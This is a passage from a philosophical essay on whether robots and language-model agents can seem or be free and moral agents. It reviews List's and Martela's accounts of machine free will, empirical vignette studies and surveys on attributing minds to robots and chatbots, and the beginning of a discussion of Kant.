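A difference of a few milliseconds in attention falls far short of showing that people treat iCub as having aims. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues offer a link between the two kinds of evidence. Participants judged the timing of events that they or iCub had caused, which indirectly measured whether they felt some control over the robot's actions. Seeing iCub as intentional helped to predict that feeling, which would be surprising if people meant their mental descriptions of the robot only figuratively.

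### Whether people believe in robot minds

Most people seem not to believe that today's robots really have thoughts and intentions. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers whether they do. Forty-seven answered that robots lack genuine ones, 16 did not know, and three thought that robots have them. When asked whether any robot could have them in principle, including future robots, 34 ruled it out, 20 did not know and 12 thought it possible. The participants then considered 15 claims about thinking and minds, including one about whether thinking requires a nervous system, and answered the second question again. Sixty gave the same answer as before.

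This was a small pilot study with a convenience sample, and it asked about robots in general. No participant met a robot, described its behaviour in mental terms and then said whether they meant it. Still, the result makes it unlikely that everyone who responds to iCub as if it had a mind believes it has one. If virtual agency required that belief, step 1 would be doubtful for today's robots.

People may see chatbots differently. In the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, 57% allowed some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, though half of all participants gave it 6 or less out of 100. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Consciousness isn't the same as having thoughts and intentions, so these figures don't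 contradict the Swedish ones. Shevlin suspects that many users of companion chatbots are unsure how seriously they mean what they say about their chatbots.

### Language models as actors

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest a way to talk about chatbots without settling what they are. A language model can play a character, such as a helpful assistant, and words like "knows" and "wants" then describe the character. This resembles Coeckelbergh's comparison with the theatre. Dung and Thormann (2026) warn that researchers now use "roleplay" for several different, possibly contradictory ideas.

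Shevlin raises two difficulties for the stronger view that role-play is all there is. Theatregoers can predict what a character will do because a playwright and an actor, who have minds, worked it out. If a language model has no mind, something else must explain why its character is so predictable. The human writing in its training data might be enough to explain early models, which drifted between voices. Shevlin finds this explanation less convincing for current assistants, which keep a stable personality while they take in new information, use tools and cooperate with others.

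The other difficulty is practical, and it matters more to whether a robot seems to have beliefs and aims. Companies design companion chatbots to wear down the detachment an audience normally keeps. A user who wanted to treat the exchange as theatre would have to keep suppressing the social reactions the product triggers. Even if role-play correctly describes what the model does, the user may not experience it as a performance.

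Other philosophers argue that some of the apparent beliefs could be real. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions for representation under several theories, but find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reaches a firmer conclusion, that there are good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires.

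Step 1 can mostly ignore this dispute, except for a view called interpretationism, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes from Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. A robot that passed this test would have real beliefs and desires, so calling its agency "virtual" would be an understatement. But making a good impression isn't enough to pass. iCub made one in about four minutes, and nobody checked whether people had become any better at predicting what it would do.

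## What free will requires of a machine

A robot could have real beliefs and desires and still have no choice about what it did. In step 2, Coeckelbergh grants that robots will seem to have mental states but denies that those states will seem to have come about freely. He does not define freedom, and how plausible the step is depends a good deal on what freedom involves.

Some definitions rule out free will for everybody. If it took the power to override the laws of nature, or control over everything that ever shaped one's character, no human would have it either. Courts manage with something more modest. They distinguish a planned crime from harm that a sleepwalker causes, without asking whether the planner could break the laws of physics. The philosopher Christian List builds on that distinction in *Can AI systems have free will?*, and proposes three conditions:

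- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List holds that free will requires all three conditions and, perhaps with some fine-tuning, nothing more. Not everyone accepts the second, that the agent could have acted otherwise. Martin Luther, told to withdraw his criticism of the Church, supposedly answered that he could do no other. Dennett took this as a free act by someone who could not have acted otherwise. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

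The third condition needs a more exact definition. An intention controls an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without the intention, the person would not perform the action.
2. With the intention, the person would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances.

When someone raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee, the intention to vote "yes" normally causes the movement. The person would not have raised the arm without that intention, but would still have raised it if they had the same intention and were sitting in a different chair. The exact pattern of firing neurons is a worse candidate for the cause, because a slightly different pattern could have corresponded to the same intention and raised the same arm.

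List judges whether a system meets the conditions by looking at how people explain behaviour. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them in light of some goal, and chose accordingly. List argues that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and desires reasons this way, and so assumes that the agent had options. If treating a system as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so, he takes that as good evidence that it is one, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity. Dennett went further and defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be successfully predicted this way, whereas List treats such success only as evidence.

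### A thermostat, a chess computer and a language model

A thermostat fails List's test because a plain mechanical description explains its behavior just as well as one that gives it beliefs. It still does surprisingly well on causal control. If it "believed" that the room was cold, it would switch on the heating, in this room or any similar one, and without that "belief" it would not.

It is less clear whether a chess computer has free will. It considers the legal moves, scores them and plays the best, which sounds like choosing, but List denies it free will because one could equally describe it by a rule that assigns exactly one next position to each position on the board, without mentioning options. Yet nobody sitting at the board could use such a rule, which is why Dennett recommended the intentional stance for chess computers. List also allows that a system may count as a chooser if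 it is so complex that other explanations are infeasible in practice. By that standard, a strong chess program seems to have a fair claim to be a chooser, though only of chess moves. List accepts that free will may come in degrees.

Suppose that the care robot runs on a language model. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes how such a model produces an answer. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The system then takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because this description doesn't refer to the missed dose or the daughter, anyone asking why the robot kept quiet will find it more useful to suppose that the robot thought missing the dose was harmless and wanted to respect the patient's wishes.

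One could test that explanation with the two counterfactuals. The first is to tell the robot that missing this tablet is dangerous and see whether it still keeps quiet. The second is to restore the original facts and change something irrelevant, such as the wording of the request. The robot's apparent beliefs explain its behavior if it responds to the danger and ignores the wording, but not if it gives in whenever the patient says "please" twice.

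List treats whether such beliefs exist as largely an empirical question. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might develop beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably track where places are and when events happened. Their finding is evidence that the models represent places and times, but causal control also requires those representations to guide what the system does.

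Keshet thinks no model of this kind could pass. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet argues that a language model's outputs, too, are about things only because people interpret them that way, and that the model isn't committed to them. It may produce a claim that people ought to keep promises and later produce a justification for breaking one, with no capacity to reconcile the two. In Keshet's view, even a "reasoning" model that drafts several answers and picks the most common one selects by statistics and does not weigh reasons.

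The argument from statistics seems hasty. A description of neurons doesn't mention reasons either, and List points out that a correct low-level description does not make a higher-level one false. Keshet's account of training, in which models only learn to predict human text, is also incomplete for current systems, because developers then train the models on the results of the models' own attempts at tasks. The example about promises is stronger because it concerns behaviour. A robot that dropped its commitments whenever the conversation changed would fail the second counterfactual. But this would have to be shown for each robot and cannot be inferred from how a model picks its next word.

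In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) looked at behaviour and reached the opposite conclusion. Porter gave language models moral dilemmas, then added personal relationships or social pressure and asked them to reconsider. The models adjusted their judgements, which Porter counts as responsiveness to reasons and hence as a form of free will. But social pressure is often a bad reason to change one's mind, so a test that counts every adjustment in a model's favour can't show whether the model is thoughtful or just pliable.

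### Fixed in its parts, open in its choices

Porter set the models' "temperature" to zero, which removes randomness, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. This makes the system deterministic: its state at any moment fixes everything it does next. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even in a deterministic world, and almost 60% of the philosophers in a survey List cites described themselves as compatibilists. Many compatibilists give up the requirement that a free agent could have done otherwise, but List keeps it, so he has to explain how a deterministic machine could have options.

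List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, answers that determinism can hold at one level of description and fail at another. For example, suppose the care robot's circuits can be in four exact states, p, p\*, q and q\*, and the laws of physics always take p to q and p\* to q\*. We can also describe the robot only by what it believes, wants and does. In that description, p and p\* both count as A, in which the robot is considering the patient's request. State q counts as B, in which it agrees to keep quiet, and q\* counts as B\*, in which it refuses.

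| Description | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits, first history | p | q |
| Circuits, second history | p\* | q\* |
| Robot as agent, first history | A | B |
| Robot as agent, second history | A | B\* |

Under determinism, any two histories that match up to some moment must also match from then on. The two circuit histories never match, so they are consistent with this rule, but the two histories of the robot as an agent violate it because they match at time 1 and differ at time 2. State A can be followed by either B or B\*, although each circuit state has only one possible successor. List calls B and B\* "agentially possible", and says people mean this kind of possibility when they ask what somebody can do.

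An obvious reply is that A merely leaves something out. Jesús Zamora, a reader of List's Brains Blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, compared List's view to the weather. Figures for temperature, pressure and wind may not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, but this doesn't give the atmosphere two real futures. List argues in the post that a level of description is as real as physics if science can't do without it, and that whether a level is deterministic depends only on the states at that level.

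*No Easy Compatibilism* argues the point using Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature entail everything anyone does. Nobody has a choice about either, so nobody has a choice about what follows from them. List's levels don't seem to help, because what an agent does depends on the physical facts. If all of those are held fixed, the robot in state p will agree. For refusal to be possible, List has to let the physical past vary, so that the robot might have been in p\*. Some traditional compatibilists say openly that the past need not be held fixed, and accept that this sounds odd. Gebharter (2019) also argues against List in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, using a probabilistic model that starts from List's own assumptions.

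Engineers could run this test on a robot by saving its exact state and replaying the conversation a hundred times, and they would get the same answer each time. The daughter might well conclude that the robot never had a choice. But if the world is deterministic, a perfect replay of her own morning would also come out the same way, and the only difference is that nobody can perform it. The critics seem right that List has not shown that a robot in state p could have refused. His example still supports the more limited conclusion needed here, that deterministic circuits leave a robot no worse off with respect to free will than a person in a deterministic world.

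The example also has to be compatible with causal control. If p and p\* differ only by a stray voltage, the robot's decision depends on noise, which is hardly freedom. In the Brains Blog post, List replies that having several options is different from choosing among them at random. This reply works best if the options are open while the robot is still considering the request, and if the intention it then forms reliably leads to the act. List also concedes that free will in his sense would be refuted if human psychology itself turned out to be deterministic. A robot should likewise lack free will in this sense if its beliefs and aims always fixed its next choice, however sensible that choice was.

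### Martela's claim about existing agents

List offers a framework and does not claim that any current system has free will. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies List's three conditions and concludes that some current systems have it. Developers have combined language models with memory and components for planning and carrying out actions. The resulting agents set themselves goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics in response to what happens. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain their behaviour is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

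Martela discusses two cases: Voyager, a real agent that plays the building game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imagined assassin drone. If Voyager sets out to make an iron pickaxe and finds no iron nearby, an observer who knows its goal can predict that it will look elsewhere. This would be very hard to work out from the probabilities of individual tokens. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela gives Spitenik the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft and thinks his conclusion applies broadly to current agents that run on language models.

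Martela says the agents have "functional free will". An observer decides from the outside whether they must assume free choice to understand the system. Martela told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that nobody can observe anything from the inside. He doesn't claim that the agents are conscious, or that they have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect.

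List broadly agrees with the approach but would drop the word "functional", because it might suggest that machines have an inferior version of something people have in full. According to List, free will exists only at the level of agents, whether the agent is a person or a machine, so there is no superior physical kind to contrast it with.

Martela's argument must rest mainly on Voyager, because an imaginary drone has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. But choice may not be the only viable explanation even of Voyager's behavior. An engineer might predict much of it from the written instructions for selecting its next task. Explaining how Voyager follows those instructions may require referring to its goals, but that would have to be shown. Martela's argument is stronger if limited to the claim that goals and alternatives provide the most useful explanation.

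### Predictable machines

Some researchers think that free will must be unpredictable. In a paper for Romportl, Ircing and colleagues' *Beyond AI* (2013), Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan defined it partly as the ability to change one's intentions "deliberately and unpredictably". The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed a simpler kind of free will for robots, in which a robot works out its possible actions and their consequences, then decides which action is preferable. Krausová and Hazan thought this too simple to match human minds. They suggested adding a generator of quantum randomness so that a machine could make a completely illogical decision at any time.

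List replies that his friends can predict he won't order an alcoholic drink in a restaurant, because he dislikes them, but the order is still up to him. People are often predictable because they act for reasons that others understand. Keshet, who disagrees with List about nearly everything else, also holds that randomness does not make anyone the author of an action. If the care robot used a quantum coin toss to decide whether to tell the daughter, it would be less predictable and, if anything, less in control.

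In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explores a more demanding idea called "Knightian freedom", a physical unpredictability so deep that nobody could even assign probabilities to the outcomes. A quantum coin doesn't provide this, since its odds are known. A robot that engineers can copy would be unlikely to have it, because they could run the copy first and see what happened. A robot without Knightian freedom could still act for reasons, though, and Aaronson presents such freedom as only one aspect of free will, leaving others aside as possibly beyond science.

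### Machines that wait for instructions

A self-driving car stays parked until somebody gives it a destination, and many chatbots do nothing until a user types. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that such machines therefore do not act on their own. Because people start, supervise and manage what the machines do, he argued that we should speak of collaborations between humans and robots.

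List answers that a system can exercise free will while it is active, even if somebody else has to activate it. A hibernating animal does not lose its agency for good, and a plumber who goes out only when called still exercises agency in deciding on arrival which pipe to replace. List adds that initiative is a matter of degree. For example, a drone with a standing order to watch a coastline might respond for months to threats that nobody had defined in advance.

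*Generative Agents* (2023) shows how little prompting a machine may need. It describes a simulated town of 25 characters, each driven by a language model. A user gave one character the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, the characters spread invitations, made new acquaintances, asked each other out and turned up together at the right time. The user did not choose the guests or arrange the dates. Nyholm could object that a human still supplied the idea, but people often throw parties at someone else's suggestion too.

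### Goals that somebody else chose

A harder problem is that the care robot got its aims from its manufacturer. Philosophers use similar cases in manipulation arguments against compatibilism. Suppose neuroscientists secretly rewire a man's brain to make him selfish. He weighs his options, decides that a rival is in his way and kills him. He has beliefs, desires and control over his actions, yet he looks more like the scientists' instrument than a free agent. Derk Pereboom, who developed a well-known version of the argument, asks how this case differs from one in a deterministic world where causes that began before the man's birth made him equally selfish. If it doesn't differ, nobody in a deterministic world is free.

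List answers that free will does not require control over one's whole causal history. People don't choose their genes or parents, but courts still hold them responsible. He compares AI systems to corporations, which can seem to be controlled by outside forces. Kendy Hess has argued that corporations nevertheless act for their own reasons. For example, an insurance company can decide whether to contest a claim even though it did not choose to be an insurance company.

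This removes the objection that designers make freedom impossible merely by supplying the first goals. The case of the rewired man is harder to answer this way. List's conditions concern what a person's beliefs and desires do, not where they came from, so the man appears to meet them. List must either call him free or add a condition about his past. But developers of language models are less like the neuroscientists than the objection implies, because their models often behave in ways nobody planned.

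A manufacturer's continuing power over a robot seems more troubling than its original choice of the robot's goals. If the patient persuades the robot on Monday to respect her privacy, an overnight update could give it different priorities. The robot would still act on its aims, but the company would control what they are.

### Freedom without feeling

On the standard account, choosing freely involves deliberation, and deliberation requires consciousness. List separates free will from consciousness. Consciousness concerns what experiences are like for the one who has them, while his three conditions for free will describe abilities that others can investigate. A philosophical zombie could meet all three conditions without feeling anything. A being that had experiences but didn't choose or control anything would be conscious but not free. Feeling free would not be enough either, because the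 feeling could be an illusion.

Some researchers, including the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, see free will and consciousness as connected. List accepts that free will would require consciousness if having intentions did. Keshet's argument also suggests a link, because it requires a system's states to mean something to the system itself. The dispute then depends on whether a belief has to feel like anything, and Semler's example of a traveller who packs a passport because Switzerland is a country suggests that it does not. Even a machine with free will might not be morally responsible. List and Martela both hold that responsibility requires more, and List thinks that great apes probably have free will without moral responsibility.

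### Meeting the conditions and looking free

Step 2 is about where a robot's mental states seem to come from, while List's conditions are about their effects. The care robot's concern for its patient could come directly from the manufacturer and still make a difference to whether the robot tells the daughter. Step 2 could therefore be true of a robot that has free will in List's sense.

List's account also gives some reason to doubt that steps 1 and 2 are compatible. If every explanation by beliefs and aims assumes options, a patient who explains the robot's silence this way has already assumed that it could have spoken. But people don't always notice what their explanations assume. For example, a chess player who expects the computer to protect its queen is unlikely to think of it as free to give the queen away.

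A system could also meet all the conditions and look like office software. For example, an agent could allocate hospital beds, weighing each patient's needs and revising its plans through the night, while the nurses see only a list at seven in the morning. By contrast, a toy with twenty recorded sentences and a timer could pause, sigh and announce that it had changed its mind. A child might think the toy had free will, although the timer explains everything it does. When a hidden experimenter operated iCub, the free agent of sorts that visitors met was the experimenter, not the robot.

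Ordinary observers cannot apply List's test, which requires comparing rival explanations of what a system does. The daughter on the phone knows nothing about the robot's internal states and has never tried changing its beliefs one at a time. She can judge the robot only by how it talks, which may reveal little about its decision-making.

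## When observers see free will in a machine

The daughter will form some view of whether the robot had a choice, even though she cannot run List's test. Step 2 is a prediction about views like hers. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such views in several experiments, most of them vignette studies, in which people read a short description of a case and answer questions about it.

### Robots that behave exactly like people

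Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall report two of these studies in a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (2020), edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims. The first analysed answers from 324 Georgia State University students, most of whom read about future robots with metal and plastic bodies and computers for brains. These robots look, talk and act just like humans, and only something like an X-ray can reveal what they are.

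The students then read what some of these robots did. Taylor yelled when a car door slammed on Taylor's hand. Sam knocked a glass of water over somebody and apologised profusely. Kelly freed a whining dog's paw from a grate and petted its head. Ryan stood in a supermarket aisle for a minute with a box of cereal in each hand before choosing one. A control group read about humans who did the same things.

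Everyone rated statements from 1 to 7, including eight about free will, such as whether the robots (or humans) can make choices, could do otherwise and control their actions. The students ascribed far less free will to the robots than to the humans. The published statistics imply a gap of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of study. This supports step 2, though slightly less strongly than the gap suggests, because the robots were rated near the middle of the scale. The students were therefore unsure about the robots rather than convinced that they were unfree.

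The study gives less support to the most natural reason for believing step 2, that a robot's aims seem unfree because a designer put them there. Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others read that programmers had supplied everything in advance. If implanted aims made robots seem less free, the robots that learned should have seemed freer, but the study found no discernible difference. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may think of all robots as preprogrammed, and that a few sentences cannot change this.

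It is also unclear why the students were reluctant to attribute free will to the robots. The robots differed from the humans in their origin, their material and their computer brains, and the word "robot" may have had an effect by itself. Stories about aliens could help separate these factors, since aliens are not human but nobody built them. Nahmias and colleagues say they are running such studies.

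### Feelings and deliberation

Nahmias and colleagues built on an experiment that Shepherd (2014) describes in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*. In it, 179 adults read about Sal, a humanoid machine that sees that a man has left his wallet on a coffee shop table. Sal returns the wallet in some versions and steals it in others. Sal always behaves just like a human, but some participants read that such machines feel pain, experience emotions and consciously deliberate, while others read that they do none of these things.

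Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, whether Sal acted of his own free will. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the non-conscious one. It made no difference whether he stole the wallet or gave it back.

The first of these figures casts some doubt on step 2. The participants knew that humans had built Sal, and most of them still agreed that he acted freely. So knowing that somebody built a machine doesn't always stop people from seeing it as free. But an experimenter can declare that Sal is conscious, whereas nobody can tell the care robot's patient with any authority that the robot is conscious.

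The lower figure resembles one that Shepherd found for a human being in another experiment. People read about Jim, who has no conscious control over his left hand. It sometimes unbuttons his shirt while his right hand is buttoning it. In a bar, Jim loses $100 at darts and one of his hands punches the winner. When the hand he controls threw the punch, people rated his free will above 5 out of 6. When the other hand threw it, the average was 2.91 if Jim was a violent man and 2.14 if he was peaceful. The punch suited the situation, and a violent Jim might have been pleased with it, but people were reluctant to call it free when he had not consciously directed it. They may be similarly reluctant to see free will in a non-conscious robot.

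In the second study by Nahmias and colleagues, 278 students read either that the robots really felt pain and emotions or that they only appeared to. The students ascribed more free will to the conscious robots, but only by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the difference was borderline significant (p = .05). Shepherd had found a larger difference of two points on a six-point scale.

One likely reason is that Shepherd described his non-conscious machines as not "consciously deliberating" about what to do, whereas Nahmias and colleagues left deliberation out of their descriptions. Someone who learns that Sal never consciously deliberates has good reason to doubt that he chose anything, whatever they think about his feelings. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different kinds of participants and asked different questions.

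Nahmias and colleagues then looked for an explanation of their small effect. The students who read about conscious robots rated them as more capable of emotion, and robots rated higher for emotion were also rated higher for free will. Once the researchers controlled for emotion, the effect of consciousness fell from 0.31 to almost nothing. It did not seem to matter to the free will ratings whether the robots really experienced the smell of food or the sound of music.

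The emotions more strongly linked to free will included guilt, shame, pride and regret, along with caring about oneself and others. The philosopher Peter Strawson argued that we hold people responsible through emotions of this sort, such as resentment and gratitude. Nahmias and colleagues add that a free agent must be able to care about its choices, and that nothing can matter to something without feelings.

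The statistics don't establish this explanation, because the students rated emotion and free will in the same questionnaire, and anyone inclined to see robots as human-like could have rated both highly. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, provide better evidence that perceived feelings can make a machine seem more independent, because they varied what participants were told about the machine's feelings. They ran four experiments, with 2,702 people in all, about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. In one experiment, some participants read that Corion had senses, feelings and moods, and that a cool breeze had given it intense pleasure, while others read that it felt nothing.

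Participants who read about the feelings rated Corion about 37 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for abilities such as self-control and deciding on goals. Participants also rated Corion as more capable of feeling when it was described as independent, though this effect was somewhat smaller. The scale did not mention free will, but in a pilot study, people ranked free will among the abilities central to autonomy and also associated it with sentience.

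### Whether somebody can steer the robot

Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, tested two other things that people might know about a robot. In their largest study, 300 people read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. Some read that the machine was deterministic, so that the same inputs would produce exactly the same behaviour every time, and others that its behaviour could vary. A third group read that the scientists who built it could usually predict what it would do and so could often steer it. The last group read that the scientists could not do this, even though they knew its mechanisms in detail. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

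| Humanoid | Acts from beliefs and desires | Deliberates and chooses | Has free will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.54 | 2.33 | 1.96 |
| Not deterministic | 3.66 | 4.06 | 3.38 |
| Steerable | 3.54 | 3.59 | 2.91 |
| Not steerable | 3.69 | 4.26 | 3.90 |

Compatibilists may think people are wrong to rate the deterministic machine's free will so low, but step 2 concerns only how robots seem to people. Unpredictability made the machines look freer only up to a point, and none of the four reached the midpoint of the free will scale.

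The two lower rows come close to the robot that Coeckelbergh described. People found beliefs and desires about equally useful for explaining the steerable and unsteerable machines, but saw less free will in the steerable one. So a machine can seem less free without seeming to lose its beliefs and desires. Determinism, by contrast, lowered both judgments, which suggests that people do not always make them separately.

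These results may also explain why learning made no difference to the students in Georgia. People seem to care less about where a robot's aims came from than about whether somebody can still control what it does. If so, a care robot would look less free if its manufacturer advertised overnight updates, but letting it learn from its patient would do little to make it look freer. Nobody has directly compared the effects of updates and learning.

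### What counts as the robot's appearance

Without an X-ray machine, a character in the students' story who met Taylor would take Taylor for a human, and would presumably ascribe as much free will to Taylor as the control group ascribed to humans. So step 2 holds only for observers who know Taylor is a robot. To save step 2, Coeckelbergh would have to count that knowledge as part of the robot's appearance.

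That would change the subject of step 5. Engineers could not make a robot seem free by improving its behaviour, because Taylor's behaviour is already perfect. They would have to wait for people to change their minds about machines, or not disclose that they had built one.

It would also weaken his argument from everyday life, where people treat colleagues as free without investigating their minds. The experiments suggest that people can do this partly because they already know the colleague is human. Without that assumption, they give the same yell and apology much less weight. Anyone who wants to judge by performance alone has to explain why people should ignore whether an agent is human, which they evidently find important. One could argue that people are prejudiced against machines, but then the defence of virtual moral agency would no longer rest on how people ordinarily judge.

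However, a defender of performance could fairly object that nobody in these studies saw a robot perform. Participants read only half a sentence saying that it acts just like a human, and the word "robot" may easily outweigh that. A neighbour who had known Taylor for ten years before learning that Taylor was a robot would have much more behaviour to weigh against the discovery.

The experiments with iCub give some support to this complaint. People could see that iCub was a robot, but when it behaved like a human they were still more likely to explain its behaviour by mental states. However, the researchers asked about mental states in general rather than free will in particular. To test step 2 properly, researchers would have to let people interact with a convincing robot for weeks and then ask them whether it acts freely.

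More than a quarter of the people who read about the non-conscious Sal did not agree that such a machine made sense. They apparently found it hard to believe that something could behave just like a human and feel nothing. People like them might take sufficiently humanlike behavior as evidence that a machine is conscious, and could then see it as having free will.

### Chatbots that people really use

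Few researchers have asked about free will in machines that already exist. In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) asked participants whether a self-driving car had "acted freely" when the man in the driving seat was not touching the wheel, and concluded that people do not ascribe free will to machines. The study is very weak evidence of what the public believes, because it used a convenience sample of 25 people who could answer only yes or no.

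*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers much better evidence. In November 2024, the researchers asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to rate language models from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities. The answers fell into three groups. Cognitive capacities, such as knowing and remembering, averaged 4.60, those they called emotional averaged 1.75, and physical ones, such as feeling tired, averaged 1.12.

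The researchers let the pattern of answers determine the groups, and free will fell into the emotional group. This fits the results of Nahmias and colleagues rather well. But intentions and beliefs fell into the same group. People seemed to think a language model knows a lot and can reason but has neither aims nor freedom. That agrees with step 2 but adds to the doubts about step 1.

Some participants watched a video of less than five minutes before answering. One version presented language models as companions with intentions and raised the average for the emotional group to 2.15, compared with 1.62 for everyone else. Another version explained how the models generate text and did not lower people's ratings. Those ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly fall further, so the result doesn't show that learning how a machine works makes no difference. The companion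 video had a similar effect on a new set of participants in August 2025.

People who deny that chatbots control their actions often mention how chatbots work. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies from chatbots, about 39% of participants explained their views on whether chatbots are responsible by saying that chatbots are only programmed code, or, as one wrote, "nothing more than an elaborate set of code." Another 30% pointed to a lack of consciousness. The same two considerations mattered in the stories about humanoid robots. Attachment does not necessarily remove them. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that users denied chatbots "real" human qualities even while forming relationships with them.

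For *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina asked 500 American users of language models whether the one they used most acts as if it makes moral judgements about right and wrong. Forty-three per cent said that it does at least a little of the time, including 7% who said much of the time. Another 33% said not at all, and 24% didn't know. The survey did not include a question about free will.

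Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Forty-two per cent agreed that AI makes moral judgements and 28% disagreed. Among the heaviest users 58% agreed, compared with 18% of the lightest. Similarly, 53% of heavy users and 12% of light users agreed that AI cares about the user's well-being. The survey cannot show whether familiarity makes a chatbot seem more caring or whether people who already find it caring use it more.

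These users also disagree sharply with one another, so a chatbot may not appear the same way to everyone. In written comments that the Imagining the Digital Future Center published from the 2026 survey, one person called AI "my friend, adviser and consultant", while another wrote that it isn't real and consists of "sets of algorithms and data".

The Elon figures do not contradict step 2, because someone can think a chatbot judges right and wrong without thinking it does so freely. But if many people think this, step 3 is doubtful, since it assumes that a machine that seems unfree will not seem moral either. Chen and colleagues found very low ratings for the group of capacities that includes free will, while two in five companion users saw moral judgement. The two studies asked different people, so a single survey asking both questions would test this better.

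### Refusing, changing one's mind and regretting

None of these studies shows which behaviours make a machine look free, though they offer some clues. Refusing a request is an obvious candidate, because it shows that the person asking cannot control the machine. If the care robot won't lie to the daughter however often the patient asks, it may seem to have a will of its own. But the patient could also suspect that the manufacturer has forbidden it to lie, and then the refusal would only show that the manufacturer controls the robot.

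If the robot gave reasons that fit the case, they might help her tell the difference. A robot that refused every request in the same words would resemble the deterministic humanoid. A robot that kept quiet about a missed tablet when it was harmless, but not when it was dangerous, would at least seem to be deciding something.

A robot might also look free if it changed its mind. In another of the Corion experiments, participants who read that Corion had dropped some calculations to read about wind rated its autonomy at about 75 out of 100. Those who read that Corion could not turn itself on rated it at about 12. But the first group also read that Corion acts independently, so it is impossible to tell how much the change of plan contributed. Ryan's minute of hesitation over the cereal evidently did not persuade the students that robots are as free as people. A robot that changed its mind whenever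 the patient complained would look as easy to control as one that never changed its mind.

Regret has the best support, because Nahmias and colleagues found a link between free will and emotions such as guilt. Yet Sam apologised profusely for the spilled water, and the students still saw much less free will in the robots than in humans. An apology is easy to produce, and it seems to matter more whether people believe that the robot feels sorry. The care robot might be more convincing if regret changed its later behaviour, for example if it mentioned the missed tablet again a week afterwards without being prompted.

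Nahmias and colleagues suggest that fiction shows what would make a robot seem free. In *Blade Runner*, *A.I.* and *Westworld*, they write, the robots do not seem free until they appear to care about what happens to them, for instance by fearing death. Viewers know that these characters are artificial, so a performance can outweigh that knowledge, at least in fiction. But human actors play the parts, and a film can show a robot that is frightened when nobody else is in the room, whereas the patient sees her robot only when it has an audience.

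## Seeming to act on a moral law

In step 3, Coeckelbergh infers that a robot which does not seem free will not seem to apply "the moral law" or use moral imagination either. The claim about the moral law is the more Kantian of the two. Kant thought that freedom and the moral law belong together, but his conceptions of both were demanding, and a robot might seem to meet some of his requirements without seeming free.

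### Kant's test

Kant's test applies to maxims. A maxim is the rule a person is actually acting on, including what they hope to achieve by it. For example, a man who needs money might think, "I will promise to repay this loan, although I know I can't, because that will get me the cash." Kant asks whether the man could also will that everyone act on this maxim. If everyone short of money made such promises, no lender would believe them, and the man's promise would not get him a loan. Kant adds that people who do wrong usually want everyone else to follow the rule they are breaking, with an exception for themselves.

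The test is easy to confuse with the Golden Rule. Olson (2026) stresses in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that the test is whether the borrower can will a world of false promises and his own promise together without contradiction, not whether he would like that world.

Some maxims fail in a different way. A world in which nobody helped anyone could exist, but Kant thought no one could consistently will it, since everyone may need help at some point. He concluded that people have a strict duty not to make lying promises and a looser duty to help others, with some choice about whom to help and when.

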